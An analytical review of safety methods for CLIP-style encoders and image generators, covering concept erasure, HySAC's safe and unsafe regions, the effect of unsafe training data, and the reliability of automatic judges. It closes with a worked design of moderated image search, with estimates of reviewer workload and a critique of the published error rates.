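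The usual scores for picture quality are FID and CLIP similarity. FID compares the statistics of whole collections of pictures, so a generator can score well even if individual pictures don't match their prompts. CLIP similarity compares each picture with its prompt, but CLIP is weak at details such as the number of objects.

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues instead used TIFA, a test made up of questions about each generated picture. For an invented prompt such as "two red cups on a blue tray", the questions would be how many cups there are and what colour the tray is. Models fine-tuned for safety scored substantially worse on TIFA, with errors in the number of objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

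The team traced this to the text encoder. After safety training, the embeddings of different prompts lay closer together, and the pattern of similarities between prompts had changed. They call this semantic collapse and report that it correlates strongly with the drop measured by TIFA. To counter it, they add a term to the training loss that preserves the spread of the embeddings and their similarities to each other.

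If semantic collapse only moved every embedding towards the centre by the same factor, a classifier could rescale them, and the TV between safe and unsafe inputs would stay the same. But it also distorts similarities, which is more serious because prompts that used to be distinct may now overlap. The TIFA results don't show whether the lost distinctions include the one between safe and unsafe.

They do cast doubt on some of the earlier evidence for erasure. Yousaf and colleagues supported SafeR-CLIP by reporting a CLIP similarity of 0.234 on harmless prompts, compared with 0.231 for Safe-CLIP, but this kind of score can miss a wrong count or colour.

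### A similar trade-off in text models

Removing harmful text from a language model's training data can weaken the model's ability to identify such text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) trained models on versions of the same data with different amounts of toxic text removed. Models trained on more heavily filtered data produced less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity. Removing the least toxic text instead improved recognition. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, which was small even at the time.

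In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-1B, on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. As the share of toxic text rose, the models' activations represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts. Without intervention, these models wrote more toxic text. The team then applied inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations in a less toxic direction while the model writes. With this intervention, models trained partly on toxic text offered a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than models trained only on clean text.

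This supports the reasoning behind HySAC, whose traversal also steers away from a concept that the model represents clearly. The parallel with erasure is looser, because filtering stops a model from learning about toxic text, while redirection starts from a CLIP that has already learned about unsafe content. After redirection, CLIP's final embeddings may no longer distinguish a stabbing from a breakfast while its earlier layers still do.

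## What remains in the weights under each approach

Safe-CLIP's training leaves much of CLIP in place. It uses low-rank adaptation, which replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0+BA$ and adjusts only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, each 16 numbers wide in Safe-CLIP. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, a common size in this image encoder, training can adjust 32,768 numbers, while $W_0$ holds more than a million. A small correction can still change a model's behaviour a lot, so this count doesn't measure how much knowledge of unsafe content survives. But it does make it worth testing the objection by Poppi and colleagues in the HySAC paper that ignoring unsafe content hides a model's flaws.

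HySAC's weights keep unsafe content in a marked region, so people who want such content might use the model to find it.

### Real unsafe pictures in search results

If erasure worked perfectly, an unsafe caption would be no more likely than any other to bring up unsafe pictures. Three papers tested this by mixing real unsafe pictures with 10,000 harmless ones from the web, searching the mix with unsafe captions from ViSU, and counting how often an unsafe picture was the top result.

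| Model and source of unsafe pictures | Safe-CLIP paper | HySAC paper | SafeR-CLIP paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, NudeNet | 57.1% | 21.8% | 99.6% |
| Safe-CLIP, NudeNet | 8.4% | 7.4% | 43.1% (retrained) |
| Original CLIP, SMID | 47.8% | 44.8% | 97.0% |
| Safe-CLIP, SMID | 16.7% | 16.6% | 26.6% (retrained) |

The first two columns differ mainly because the two papers used different queries. In the Safe-CLIP paper, Poppi and colleagues searched for NudeNet's pictures using only captions about sex or nudity, and for SMID's using only captions from the other categories. The HySAC team used all 5,000 test captions for both. Most of these have nothing to do with nudity, so they bring up fewer nude pictures. The two papers nearly agree on SMID, where the choice hardly matters because the other categories cover about nine captions in ten.

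We can use this difference to estimate how much the wording of a query matters. About a tenth of ViSU's captions should concern sex or nudity, since the program picked among twenty categories at random. The original CLIP returned a nude picture first for 57.1% of those captions, so it must have done so for about 18% of the rest to give 21.8% overall. For Safe-CLIP, the same calculation gives 8.4% for captions about nudity and 7.3% for the rest, so asking for nudity hardly raises the chance of getting it. Both rates are close to the 9.1% (one in eleven) that a random ranking would give.

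This suggests that Safe-CLIP has lost most of the link between words for nudity and nude pictures. The estimate is rough because the two teams sampled their pictures separately. On SMID, the rate is well above 9.1%, so Safe-CLIP seems to have kept more of the link for violence, harm and discrimination.

The results from Yousaf and colleagues are harder to explain. They retrained Safe-CLIP, which may account for part of the rise to 43.1%, but they didn't retrain the original CLIP, so retraining can't explain its 99.6%. The choice of captions is unlikely to explain that figure either, since even captions picked to match the nude pictures gave only 57.1% in the Safe-CLIP paper. The library or the way of counting probably differed too.

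Safe-CLIP cut the rate for NudeNet's pictures in all three papers, by 85% in its own paper, 66% in the HySAC paper and 57% in the SafeR-CLIP paper. Yousaf and colleagues' control model, fine-tuned only on harmless pairs, still returned an unsafe picture first in 97.0% of searches, so the improvement comes from redirection rather than from fine-tuning in general.

How much remains and which encoder is responsible are both far less certain. In its own paper, Safe-CLIP returned an unsafe caption first for 28.8% of unsafe image queries, worse than the 8.4% for caption queries. In the SafeR-CLIP paper, image queries did better, at 13.0% against 43.1% for caption queries.

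These figures cover only the first result, but a search page usually shows many. If each of 20 results had an independent 8.4% chance of being unsafe, 83% of pages would contain at least one unsafe picture. The true share is probably lower because similar pictures tend to appear together. But retraining the encoder removes nothing from the library, so unsafe pictures can still appear further down the page even when the first result is rarely unsafe.

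### Training a generator without unsafe pictures

It would help to compare an erased model with one that never saw unsafe content. Friedrich and colleagues came close to this in *No Safe Dose*, where they repeatedly trained the same image generator on datasets that differed in size and share of unsafe pictures.

The generator, PRX, has 1.2 billion parameters and receives prompts through a frozen T5-Gemma text encoder. Each version trained for 100,000 steps with the same settings, on pictures made by other generators. LlavaGuard, the guard that follows a written policy, flagged 1.2% of the 7.94 million pictures as unsafe. The team repeated some of the flagged pictures to reach unsafe shares of 5% and 9.6% in the full collection. After training, each version generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from hostile prompts, and LlavaGuard judged the results.

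| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Number unsafe | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Most of the effect comes from small amounts of unsafe data. The first 1.2% adds four points to the unsafe output, while going from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one.

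The share of unsafe pictures seems to matter more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures produced 20.6% unsafe output in the large collection and 26.2% in a collection of one million. However, because the number of training steps was fixed, the generator saw each picture about 26 times in the smaller collection and three times in the larger one. To test whether this repetition was responsible, the team trained a version with 0.6% unsafe pictures for twice as long. Its unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%. This supports the team's view that the share matters more, although it was a single run. The smallest collection did worse than its share would predict, probably because 100,000 pictures are too few to train a good generator.

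Someone who typed harmless prompts would see none of this, because those prompts produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time regardless of the training data.

The most important result for erasure is that 16.6% of the output was still unsafe from the version trained on no pictures flagged by LlavaGuard. LlavaGuard could have missed some, so the team removed every picture that any of four guards flagged and trained again. The unsafe share fell only to 13.6%. When they trained on 1.5 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had passed, it rose to 23.1%.

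Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can combine harmless things into unsafe pictures. A model that can draw a boy, a knife and a sleeping woman may be able to draw a stabbing without an example in its training data. The results by category fit this explanation. Nudity and sexual content followed the training data most closely, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with it. A generator probably needs naked bodies in its training data to draw them well, but it can assemble a humiliating scene from ordinary parts. So even if a developer could erase every trace of the unsafe training pictures, the generator would still draw some unsafe ones.

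Whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture also depends partly on chance. The team used the version trained without flagged pictures to generate 16 pictures for each of 256 test prompts. For 57% of the prompts, none of the pictures were unsafe; for 40%, some were; and for 2%, all were. A test that generates only one picture per prompt can therefore miss prompts that sometimes produce unsafe pictures.

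### Training with a Safe-CLIP encoder

Friedrich and colleagues also trained the generator from the start with two other text encoders, the original CLIP's and Safe-CLIP's. The Safe-CLIP team had instead put its encoder into a generator that was already trained.

| Text encoder | Unsafe output, 0% unsafe training pictures | Unsafe output, 1.2% unsafe training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
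| Original CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

They report that, when the training data is clean, Safe-CLIP lowers unsafe output by 42% compared with T5-Gemma, but by 35% compared with the original CLIP, which has the same architecture. The other three guards also flagged less unsafe output with Safe-CLIP. Image quality was about the same as with CLIP, with an FID of 29.0 against 29.2.

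The CLIP and Safe-CLIP figures come from one training run for each combination of encoder and data. Repeated tests of the T5-Gemma version without unsafe pictures ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. The true spread is uncertain because the published grid of results seems to contain duplicated values. The two-point gap between T5-Gemma and CLIP could easily be due to chance. Safe-CLIP's lead over CLIP is more likely to be real, since it is about five points with either collection.

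Adding the unsafe training pictures still raised unsafe output by 3.4 points with Safe-CLIP, almost as much as with CLIP (3.8). This may be because Safe-CLIP's output still differs between some unsafe captions and safe ones, which would let the generator learn what to draw for each. But the same increase could occur if the output no longer differed, because the generator might then draw unsafe pictures for harmless prompts too. Separate results for harmless and hostile prompts would help decide between these explanations.

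The team also checked whether the remaining unsafe output depended on a single direction in T5-Gemma's embeddings. They subtracted the average embedding of 400 safe prompts from that of 400 unsafe ones, then removed that direction from every prompt while the generator ran. Unsafe output went from 15.6% to 16.8%, which is within the margin of error. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by deleting one "unsafe" direction from this encoder.

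### What later fine-tuning does

Developers often fine-tune a finished generator on attractive pictures to improve its style. Friedrich and colleagues did this with Alchemist, a set of about 3,350 such pictures that none of the four guards had flagged. Unsafe output rose in every version. Among the versions trained on the full collection, it rose most in the one that had trained on no flagged pictures, from 16.6% to 25.3%. That version remained the safest of them, but its lead over the version trained on 9.6% unsafe pictures shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

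They then repeated the test with Safe-CLIP. Fine-tuning for the original 20,000 steps ruined this version's pictures, so they used 1,000 steps for both encoders and judged a sample of 4,000 prompts.

| Text encoder | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 15.8% | 24.5% | 8.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.2% | 18.6% | 9.4 |

After fine-tuning, the Safe-CLIP version was still about six points safer than the T5-Gemma version, but less safe than the T5-Gemma version had been before fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the original model would therefore greatly overestimate the safety of the released one.

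Because the rise was similar with both encoders, Friedrich and colleagues attribute it to the generator. They suggest that it got better at drawing realistic pictures, including those requested in hostile prompts. The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning restored anything Safe-CLIP had erased.

### Why a low score cannot certify erasure

Much of the evidence on image generators depends on automatic judges. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested several of these judges on pictures whose content they already knew. The table shows the share of nude pictures that NudeNet and Q16 detected in three collections.

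| Judge | NudeNet's own data | LAION photographs | Stable Diffusion pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 49.9% | 51.1% | 56.9% |
| Q16 | 38.7% | 23.3% | 5.8% |

NudeNet was almost always right when it flagged a picture, but it missed about half of the nude ones. Q16's results are less worrying than they look because the erasure papers also use NudeNet to detect nudity.

A published rate of unsafe pictures also depends partly on how the team set up the detector. In the HySAC paper, NudeNet missed only 8.8% of a sample from its own data. Poppi and colleagues counted any picture with an unsafe class above a probability of 0.7, whereas Liu and colleagues counted detections of six exposed body parts. This difference may explain much of the gap.

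A judge that misses half of the unsafe pictures can still support a fair comparison if it misses the same share before and after erasure. Suppose a generator draws 40 nude pictures in 100 before erasure and 10 afterwards (invented numbers). A judge that detects 57% of them would flag about 23 and then 6, correctly showing a fall of about three quarters. But if erasure leaves blurred or partial nudity that the judge detects only 30% of the time, it would flag 3 of the remaining 10, and the fall would look like 87%. It therefore helped that LlavaGuard, which had not labelled ShieldCLIP's training data, confirmed the improvement.

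Liu and colleagues also found that CLIP similarity scores for pictures with and without nudity overlapped too much to show whether nudity had been erased. The scores are meant to fall when the erased concept disappears from the pictures. When asked to choose between "nude" and "properly dressed", CLIP was right for only 66% of the pictures from NudeNet's data and 78% of the generated ones. It was right at least 98% of the time for churches and parachutes. A test that works well for erasing objects may therefore be unreliable for nudity.

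Even a perfect detector could not certify that a concept is gone, because a test samples only some of a model's possible outputs. Liu and colleagues define forgetting across all outputs, as no overlap between what the original and erased models generate for the unwanted concept. Taken literally, this definition would let a model pass by generating different nude pictures, so in practice it depends on a detector. If a perfect detector finds nothing unsafe in 10,000 independently generated pictures, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe pictures is below about 0.03% for prompts like those in the test. If the detector catches only 57% of unsafe pictures, the limit rises to about 0.05%. The test gives no such limit for other kinds of prompt.

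Researchers have recovered erased concepts from image generators, and Liu and colleagues found that most of the ten erasure methods they tested resisted such recovery poorly.

### An index for people who want unsafe content

HySAC ranks the matching unsafe picture first more often than the original CLIP does. This helps moderators, but it would also help people who collect such pictures.

In the HySAC paper, Poppi and colleagues discussed this risk and pointed out that people can misuse any vision-language model, including the original CLIP. They said they would release HySAC with code that does not support traversal towards unsafe content, and that organisations could add their own restrictions, such as blocking unsafe searches entirely.

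The comparison with CLIP is a strong defence, because HySAC adds little to what a misuser can already download. OpenAI released CLIP's weights publicly in 2021. For someone willing to look through 20 results, the two models are nearly equal, with HySAC including the right unsafe picture in 99.4% of searches and CLIP in 95.9%. LAION's public classifier can already sort a collection into safe and unsafe pictures, and its accuracy on the mixed test set was only slightly below HySAC's (76.9% against 78.9%).

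Leaving traversal out of the code is a much weaker defence. The safe and unsafe regions are in the weights, and the paper explains how to move a query between them. Anyone who has the weights can write the missing step, so this restricts only people who use the code as supplied and, at most, prevents casual misuse. The Safe-CLIP team's objection to outside filters applies here too. The omission also removes a function that moderators need, although they can restore it as easily as a misuser can.

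Guard classifiers carry the same risk, because a program that discards flagged pictures needs only a small change to keep them and discard the rest. Lists of labels identify unsafe pictures even more directly. Friedrich and colleagues released safety labels for large public image collections along with their models, and they limit access to researchers. They can turn applicants away, but they can't control what happens to a copy after someone downloads it.

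### Hosted services and released weights

How much each approach protects depends on whether users have the weights. A hosted service runs the model on the operator's computers and shows users only the results, while releasing the weights gives users the model itself.

| Approach | Hosted service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | everyone searches with the erased encoder | the erasure stays in the weights unless someone changes them |
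| Explicit representation | the operator decides who can search the unsafe region | anyone with the weights can search it |
| Guard classifier | the operator can run the guard on every request | anyone with the weights can leave the guard out |

HySAC's restriction works well on a hosted service, because users can't edit the code. The operator can limit unsafe searches to moderators' accounts, log each search and withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. A stolen password or a dishonest employee could still expose the index, but the same is true of the unsafe pictures that moderators already handle.

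Once a developer releases the weights, it can't withdraw or fix the copies people have downloaded. Of the three approaches, only erasure protects someone who downloads the model and runs it without extra code. Erasure does little to hinder someone who wants to misuse the model when the original version is also public, as with CLIP.

A developer who wants this protection in a new generator has to plan for it early because, as Friedrich and colleagues point out, the text encoder is hard to replace once the main training has begun.

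## Building moderation and retrieval that keep both capacities

Suppose a photo-sharing company runs image search on its own servers over a million pictures, 1% of them unsafe. It wants moderators, but not the public, to see the unsafe matches for a query. Moderators sign in with staff accounts, and the server checks the account before returning results. A member of the public and a moderator both type the stabbing caption.

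The company could use HySAC for both the public and moderators. It could also run a redirected encoder for the public and the original CLIP for moderators, or leave CLIP unchanged and have a guard model label every picture.

### One encoder with safe and unsafe regions

With HySAC, the company computes and stores one embedding for each picture, and the text encoder gives both people's queries the same embedding. The server then moves the public's query towards the origin and the moderator's query away from it, and ranks the pictures by their distance from the moved query.

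Standard search software can do this ranking, although most of it looks for the largest inner product (multiply two lists number by number and add up the results) rather than the smallest hyperbolic distance. In the Lorentz model, the distance between a picture $p$ and a query $q$ rises with $p_0q_0-\tilde p\cdot\tilde q$. The nearest picture is therefore the one with the largest value of

$$\tilde p\cdot\tilde q-p_0q_0$$

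This is an inner product of slightly longer lists, so the company only has to add $p_0$ to each picture's list and $-q_0$ to the query's.

It is harder to decide how far to move a query. Poppi and colleagues calculate the boundary for each kind of content from that kind's average distance from the origin, $\mu_X$, and the curvature $\kappa$:

$$b_X=\mu_X+\tanh\left(\frac{\mu_X-0.8}{\kappa}\right)+1$$

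The boundary depends heavily on the learned curvature, $\kappa$. If the average distance is 0.53, the boundary is 0.54 when $\kappa$ is 0.1, the smallest value that training allows, but 1.27 when $\kappa$ is 1. A boundary of 1.27 would push the query far beyond the pictures it should find, so the company should check the boundaries against the distances in its own library.

Moving the query only changes the ranking, so a member of the public who keeps scrolling will eventually reach the unsafe pictures. To prevent this, the company can also hide every picture whose distance from the origin exceeds a cut-off. The company chooses the cut-off and who may search the unsafe region, but the labels in HySAC's training data determine which pictures end up in that region.

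HySAC's errors are hard to notice because the public search, the moderators' search and the cut-off all depend on the same distances. If HySAC places a picture of a stabbing too close to the origin, the cut-off won't hide it, so the public may see it. A moderator's query, which starts farther out, is also less likely to find it. The company has no second model that would reveal the mistake.

### One encoder for the public and another for moderators

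In a system with two encoders, the server chooses between them based on the user's account. The original CLIP handles the moderator's query and ranks the pictures of stabbings near the top. A redirected encoder such as SafeR-CLIP handles the public's query and should rank harmless pictures above the stabbings. The redirected encoder may also improve ordinary searches. Yousaf and colleagues report that SafeR-CLIP found the right photo for 52.0% of harmless ViSU captions, compared with 36.8% for the original CLIP, though SafeR-CLIP had been trained on similar captions.

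A licence may prevent a company from using a published encoder. The *Model Card* for the larger version of Safe-CLIP, for example, gives a Creative Commons licence that excludes commercial use. A company would have to get permission or train its own encoder, which requires pairs of safe and unsafe examples. The people who label those pairs decide what the public can't find. The company also decides who counts as a moderator.

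The two image encoders produce different embeddings for the same picture, so the company has to store both and keep them in sync. If a moderator deletes a picture but the server removes only one of its embeddings, the picture may still appear in the public's search results.

The company may be able to avoid the second set of picture embeddings. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP train the new text encoder against picture embeddings from the frozen original encoder, so the company could keep only the original picture embeddings and use the new text encoder for the public's queries. It would need to test this arrangement before relying on it, because the published search scores come from models with both encoders replaced.

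When a harmless query returns an irrelevant photo, the company can't tell from the server's records whether redirection or an ordinary search error caused it. But it can run a sample of the public's queries through both encoders and compare the results. The results should be similar for harmless queries, and a large difference suggests that redirection has damaged retrieval for those queries.

The most serious fault would be sending a moderator's query to the public encoder. The moderator would see a harmless photograph and might conclude that the library contained no copies of the reported picture. HySAC carries the same risk if the server moves the query in the wrong direction. In both cases, the results page should show which kind of search the server ran.

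### An unmodified encoder with a labelled index

A guard scores each picture when someone uploads it. CLIP computes the embedding, a small classifier turns it into a score, and the company stores both. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* describes this step in Curator, a tool for preparing training data. Curator feeds embeddings from OpenAI's CLIP into a version of LAION's classifier and adds the score to each picture's record. LAION also published such a score with every picture in LAION-5B.

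When the moderator and the member of the public type the stabbing caption, CLIP ranks the pictures identically for both. The moderator sees the whole list with the scores. For the public, the server should leave out every picture whose score is above the cut-off before it selects the first 20 results. Otherwise the page might be almost empty, because most of the pictures nearest to the caption are unsafe.

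The public would then see the nearest pictures that the guard had passed, perhaps of kitchen knives. It isn't clear how relevant these results would be, because nobody appears to have published unsafe-to-safe scores for CLIP with a guard. In a mixed library, the original CLIP places the designated safe photo among the first 20 results for 33.2% of unsafe captions. Removing unsafe pictures can't move that photo down, so CLIP with a perfect guard would score at least 33.2%, but we can't tell how close it would come to HySAC's 71.8%.

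The company can change the cut-off in minutes and use different cut-offs for children and adults. Changing the encoder is harder, because the company would have to recompute every embedding and train a new guard. For example, Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, published one version of LAION's classifier for embeddings of 768 numbers and another for embeddings of 512, and the code rejects any other CLIP model.

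When the guard makes a mistake, one picture gets the wrong label. If a user complains that the service hid a harmless photo or showed an unsafe one, a moderator can look up the score and correct the label. The correction also becomes a training example.

The company can't replace the labels with a program that edits queries. When Maljkovic and colleagues tested edited queries, only about 44% of the first five results were safe.

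The table compares storage for a million pictures, with 768 numbers in each CLIP embedding and four bytes for each number.

| Design | Stored for each picture | Total | Work after a change in what counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HySAC | one embedding | 3.1 GB | retrain the encoder and recompute every embedding |
| two encoders | two embeddings | 6.1 GB | retrain the public encoder and recompute its embeddings |
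| CLIP and a guard | one embedding and a score | 3.1 GB | retrain the guard and recompute every score |

Storage is cheap at this size, so the last column matters more. A guard is the easiest of the three to correct, so it is a sensible starting point for this company. If too many unsafe pictures get past the guard and reach the top of the public's results, the company can keep the labels and add a redirected text encoder for the public's queries.

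### What search engines already do

Google's SafeSearch also separates recognising explicit content from deciding who sees it. Its "Filter" setting blocks explicit results and is the default when Google's systems indicate that a user may be under 18. "Blur" obscures explicit images and is the default for everyone else, and "Off" shows them.

Australia has made a similar arrangement compulsory for web search engines. According to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, they have had to blur pornographic and extremely violent image results since 27 December 2025. eSafety's *Schedule 3* (2025), a code that technology companies helped to write, requires search engines to check the ages of people who sign in and filter both kinds of content for those who are probably children. For other users, they must blur such images by default and let adults choose filtering instead. People can still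 search without signing in, according to Information Age's *Search engine age checking rules begin in Australia*. Google's age checks accept a government ID, a selfie or credit card details.

The code requires search engines to "actively detect" pornography and high-impact violence. A redirected encoder can't do this by itself, because the service has to identify which pictures to blur. HySAC's distances could be used to label those pictures, and a guard model labels them directly.

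Search engines must also show a helpline when someone searches for information about suicide or self-injury. If the server kept only a redirected embedding of the query, the evidence that the person needs help might be lost, so a service that redirects queries should first run a classifier on the original words.

The code would not apply to the photo-sharing company, because it excludes search tools that return only material from the service itself. But the company could copy some of its provisions. One requires search engines to keep pornography and violence out of the results when users weren't searching for them. Another requires search engines to give users a simple way to give feedback on such results.

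Complaints matter because a wrong label may take months to correct, even when it is easy to see. According to Google's *What to do if your site is incorrectly flagged as explicit*, its classifiers can take two to three months to process a site owner's changes. If a site contains a lot of explicit material, Google may classify the whole site as explicit, including its harmless pages.

### Choosing a cut-off for reviewers

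The company also wants its moderators to check every picture that a classifier flags. We can estimate their workload from the error rates in the HySAC paper. On the mixed test set, HySAC wrongly flagged 16.5% of safe pictures and missed 6.8% of unsafe ones at a cut-off of 0.53. At 0.54, it wrongly flagged 3.6% and missed 23.1%. LAION's classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% and missed 11.0%.

The library has 10,000 unsafe pictures and 990,000 safe ones, so the same rates would give:

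| Classifier | Unsafe pictures found | Unsafe pictures missed | Safe pictures flagged | Pictures to check for each unsafe one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HySAC, cut-off 0.53 | 9,320 | 680 | 163,350 | 18.5 |
| HySAC, cut-off 0.54 | 7,690 | 2,310 | 35,640 | 5.6 |
| LAION's classifier on CLIP | 8,900 | 1,100 | 990 | 1.1 |

If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each picture, checking HySAC's flags would take about 480 hours at 0.53 and 120 hours at 0.54, while checking those from LAION's classifier would take about 27 hours. With HySAC at 0.53, reviewers would also see more than 17 harmless pictures for every unsafe one, and might start approving pictures out of habit.

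Lowering HySAC's cut-off from 0.54 to 0.53 finds 1,630 more unsafe pictures and adds 127,710 false alarms. Each additional unsafe picture therefore brings 78 false alarms, which take about 13 minutes to check. A company might accept that for footage of a real assault but not for mild nudity. On these figures, though, LAION's classifier would be a better choice, because it finds more unsafe pictures than HySAC does at 0.54 and raises far fewer false alarms.

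The answer depends on how common unsafe pictures are. If $\pi$ is the unsafe share of the pictures being classified, then

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{unsafe pictures found}}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FNR}}$$

In the whole library, $\pi$ is 1% and the first fraction is 99. If half of the pictures that users have reported are unsafe, the first fraction for those pictures is 1, and HySAC at 0.53 would raise only about 18 false alarms for every 100 unsafe pictures it found. The company could reasonably use the lower cut-off for reported pictures and a stricter one for the rest of the library.

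HySAC's results are sensitive to the cut-off, and raising it by 0.01 more than triples the share of unsafe pictures missed. If a later version of the model placed pictures only slightly closer to the origin, the same cut-off could miss many more unsafe ones. The company should therefore choose the cut-off again whenever it updates the encoder.

### Problems with the published error rates

The calculation for a million pictures is based on a test with 442 images, which don't look much like a photo-sharing library. According to the supplement to the HySAC paper, Poppi and colleagues took the 237 safe images from PASS, a collection of photographs without people. The 205 unsafe images came from other sources and show nudity, violence or blood, and firearms.

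A classifier that flagged every picture of a person would do well on this test, at least for nudity, but in a real library it would wrongly flag portraits, beach holidays and wrestling matches. The test is therefore a poor measure of false alarms on pictures of people, where a nudity detector is most likely to raise them. It also leaves out most of the twenty categories, including hate and self-harm.

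The set is too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. One of 237 images is 0.4%, so LAION's classifier can't have wrongly flagged 0.1% of them. If it wrongly flagged none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the 990 false alarms in the table would be more than 12,000.

The error rates also conflict with the accuracies printed beside them. Accuracy follows from the two error rates and the number of images in each class. At 0.53, for instance, the error rates imply that HySAC flagged about 39 of the 237 safe images and missed about 14 of the 205 unsafe ones. Its accuracy would then be 88.0%, but the supplement gives 78.5% and the main paper 78.9%.

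A possible explanation is that the team divided the number of errors by all 442 images instead of by the number in each class. At a cut-off of 0.51, the reported false positive rate is 53.6%, which is the share of safe images in the whole set (237 of 442). We would expect this figure if HySAC had flagged every safe image and the team had divided by 442. The table compares both readings with the reported accuracies.

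| HySAC's cut-off | Reported accuracy | Accuracy if the rates are shares of each class | Accuracy if the rates are shares of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50.7% | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| 0.52 | 59.7% | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.53 | 78.5% | 88.0% | 76.7% |
| 0.54 | 75.4% | 87.4% | 73.3% |
| 0.55 | 62.8% | 81.1% | 59.6% |

Neither reading matches exactly, but the second is within five points at every cut-off, while the first is off by up to 21. If the second is right, HySAC is considerably worse than it appears. At a cut-off of 0.53, it would have wrongly flagged about 31% of safe images and missed 15% of unsafe ones. At 0.54, it would have wrongly flagged 7% of safe images and missed half of the unsafe ones. In the company's library, the 0.53 cut-off would then produce about 305,000 false alarms instead of 163,350.

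The error rates for LAION's classifier imply an accuracy of 94.8% or 88.9%, depending on how they are read, but the paper reports 76.9%. If the reported accuracy is right and the classifier raised almost no false alarms, it must have missed about half of the unsafe images. It would still give reviewers much less work than HySAC, but it might find only 5,000 of the 10,000 unsafe pictures.

The supplement contains another probable mistake. HySAC's accuracy on the 1,000 NudeNet images is 59.6% at both 0.54 and 0.55, although its miss rate on the mixed set rises by 15 points between them.

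Given these doubts, the company can't use the published figures to decide which classifier or cut-off to use, but they show how to choose once it has error rates from its own library.

### Tests to run before launch

The company should begin by testing harmless searches, since these will be most of its traffic. It can collect queries people have typed and compare the results with the safety system on and off. It should count how often the right picture comes first, and how often an unsafe picture appears in the first 20 results.

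It should then run unsafe queries from a public account. Recall at 1 is too strict a measure for this test and the share of safe results is too lenient, so a person should judge separately whether each result is safe and whether it is relevant to the query. The queries should come from real users where possible, because models trained on ViSU do better on ViSU's machine-written captions than on other prompts.

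Running the same unsafe queries from a moderator's account shows whether staff can still find what they need. Recall at 20 is a fair measure because a moderator looking for copies will check more than one result. The test should include pictures that users have reported, along with cropped and recoloured versions of them. The company should also try to reach the moderators' results from a public account, for instance by changing the browser's request to the server.

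The company could look for unsafe pictures that the guard missed by checking a random sample of those it passed, but this is slow. With LAION's classifier and the reported error rates, about 1,100 of the 990,110 unflagged pictures would be unsafe, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one. It is quicker to run a long list of unsafe queries with the original CLIP and check the unflagged pictures near the top of the results. This finds examples to correct, but estimating the overall miss rate still requires the random sample.

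The company should measure errors separately for each category, because an average can hide a serious weakness in one of them. It needs libraries of equal size to compare categories fairly. In the HySAC supplement, the share of unsafe captions that retrieved their safe counterpart ranged from 42.5% for violence to 66.5% for self-harm. All seven categories scored above the overall figure of 30.5%, probably because Poppi and colleagues searched each one in its own smaller library. Violence covers several of the original twenty categories, so its library was probably larger, and that alone probably lowered its score.

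The number of pictures limits what each test can show. If a classifier misses none of 60 unsafe pictures in a category, the company can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. To show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 safe pictures with no false positives.

Those safe pictures should include many that resemble unsafe ones, such as surgical photographs, breastfeeding, nude paintings, war reporting, kitchen knives and antique guns. The company has to decide in advance how to label them. Google, for example, does not design SafeSearch to filter explicit content with significant artistic, educational, historical, documentary or scientific value. The company should also report the false positive rate for each group separately from the rate for ordinary photographs. If the guard flags 30% of surgical photographs, a hospital's account could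 lose nearly a third of its pictures from public search while the overall rate barely changes.
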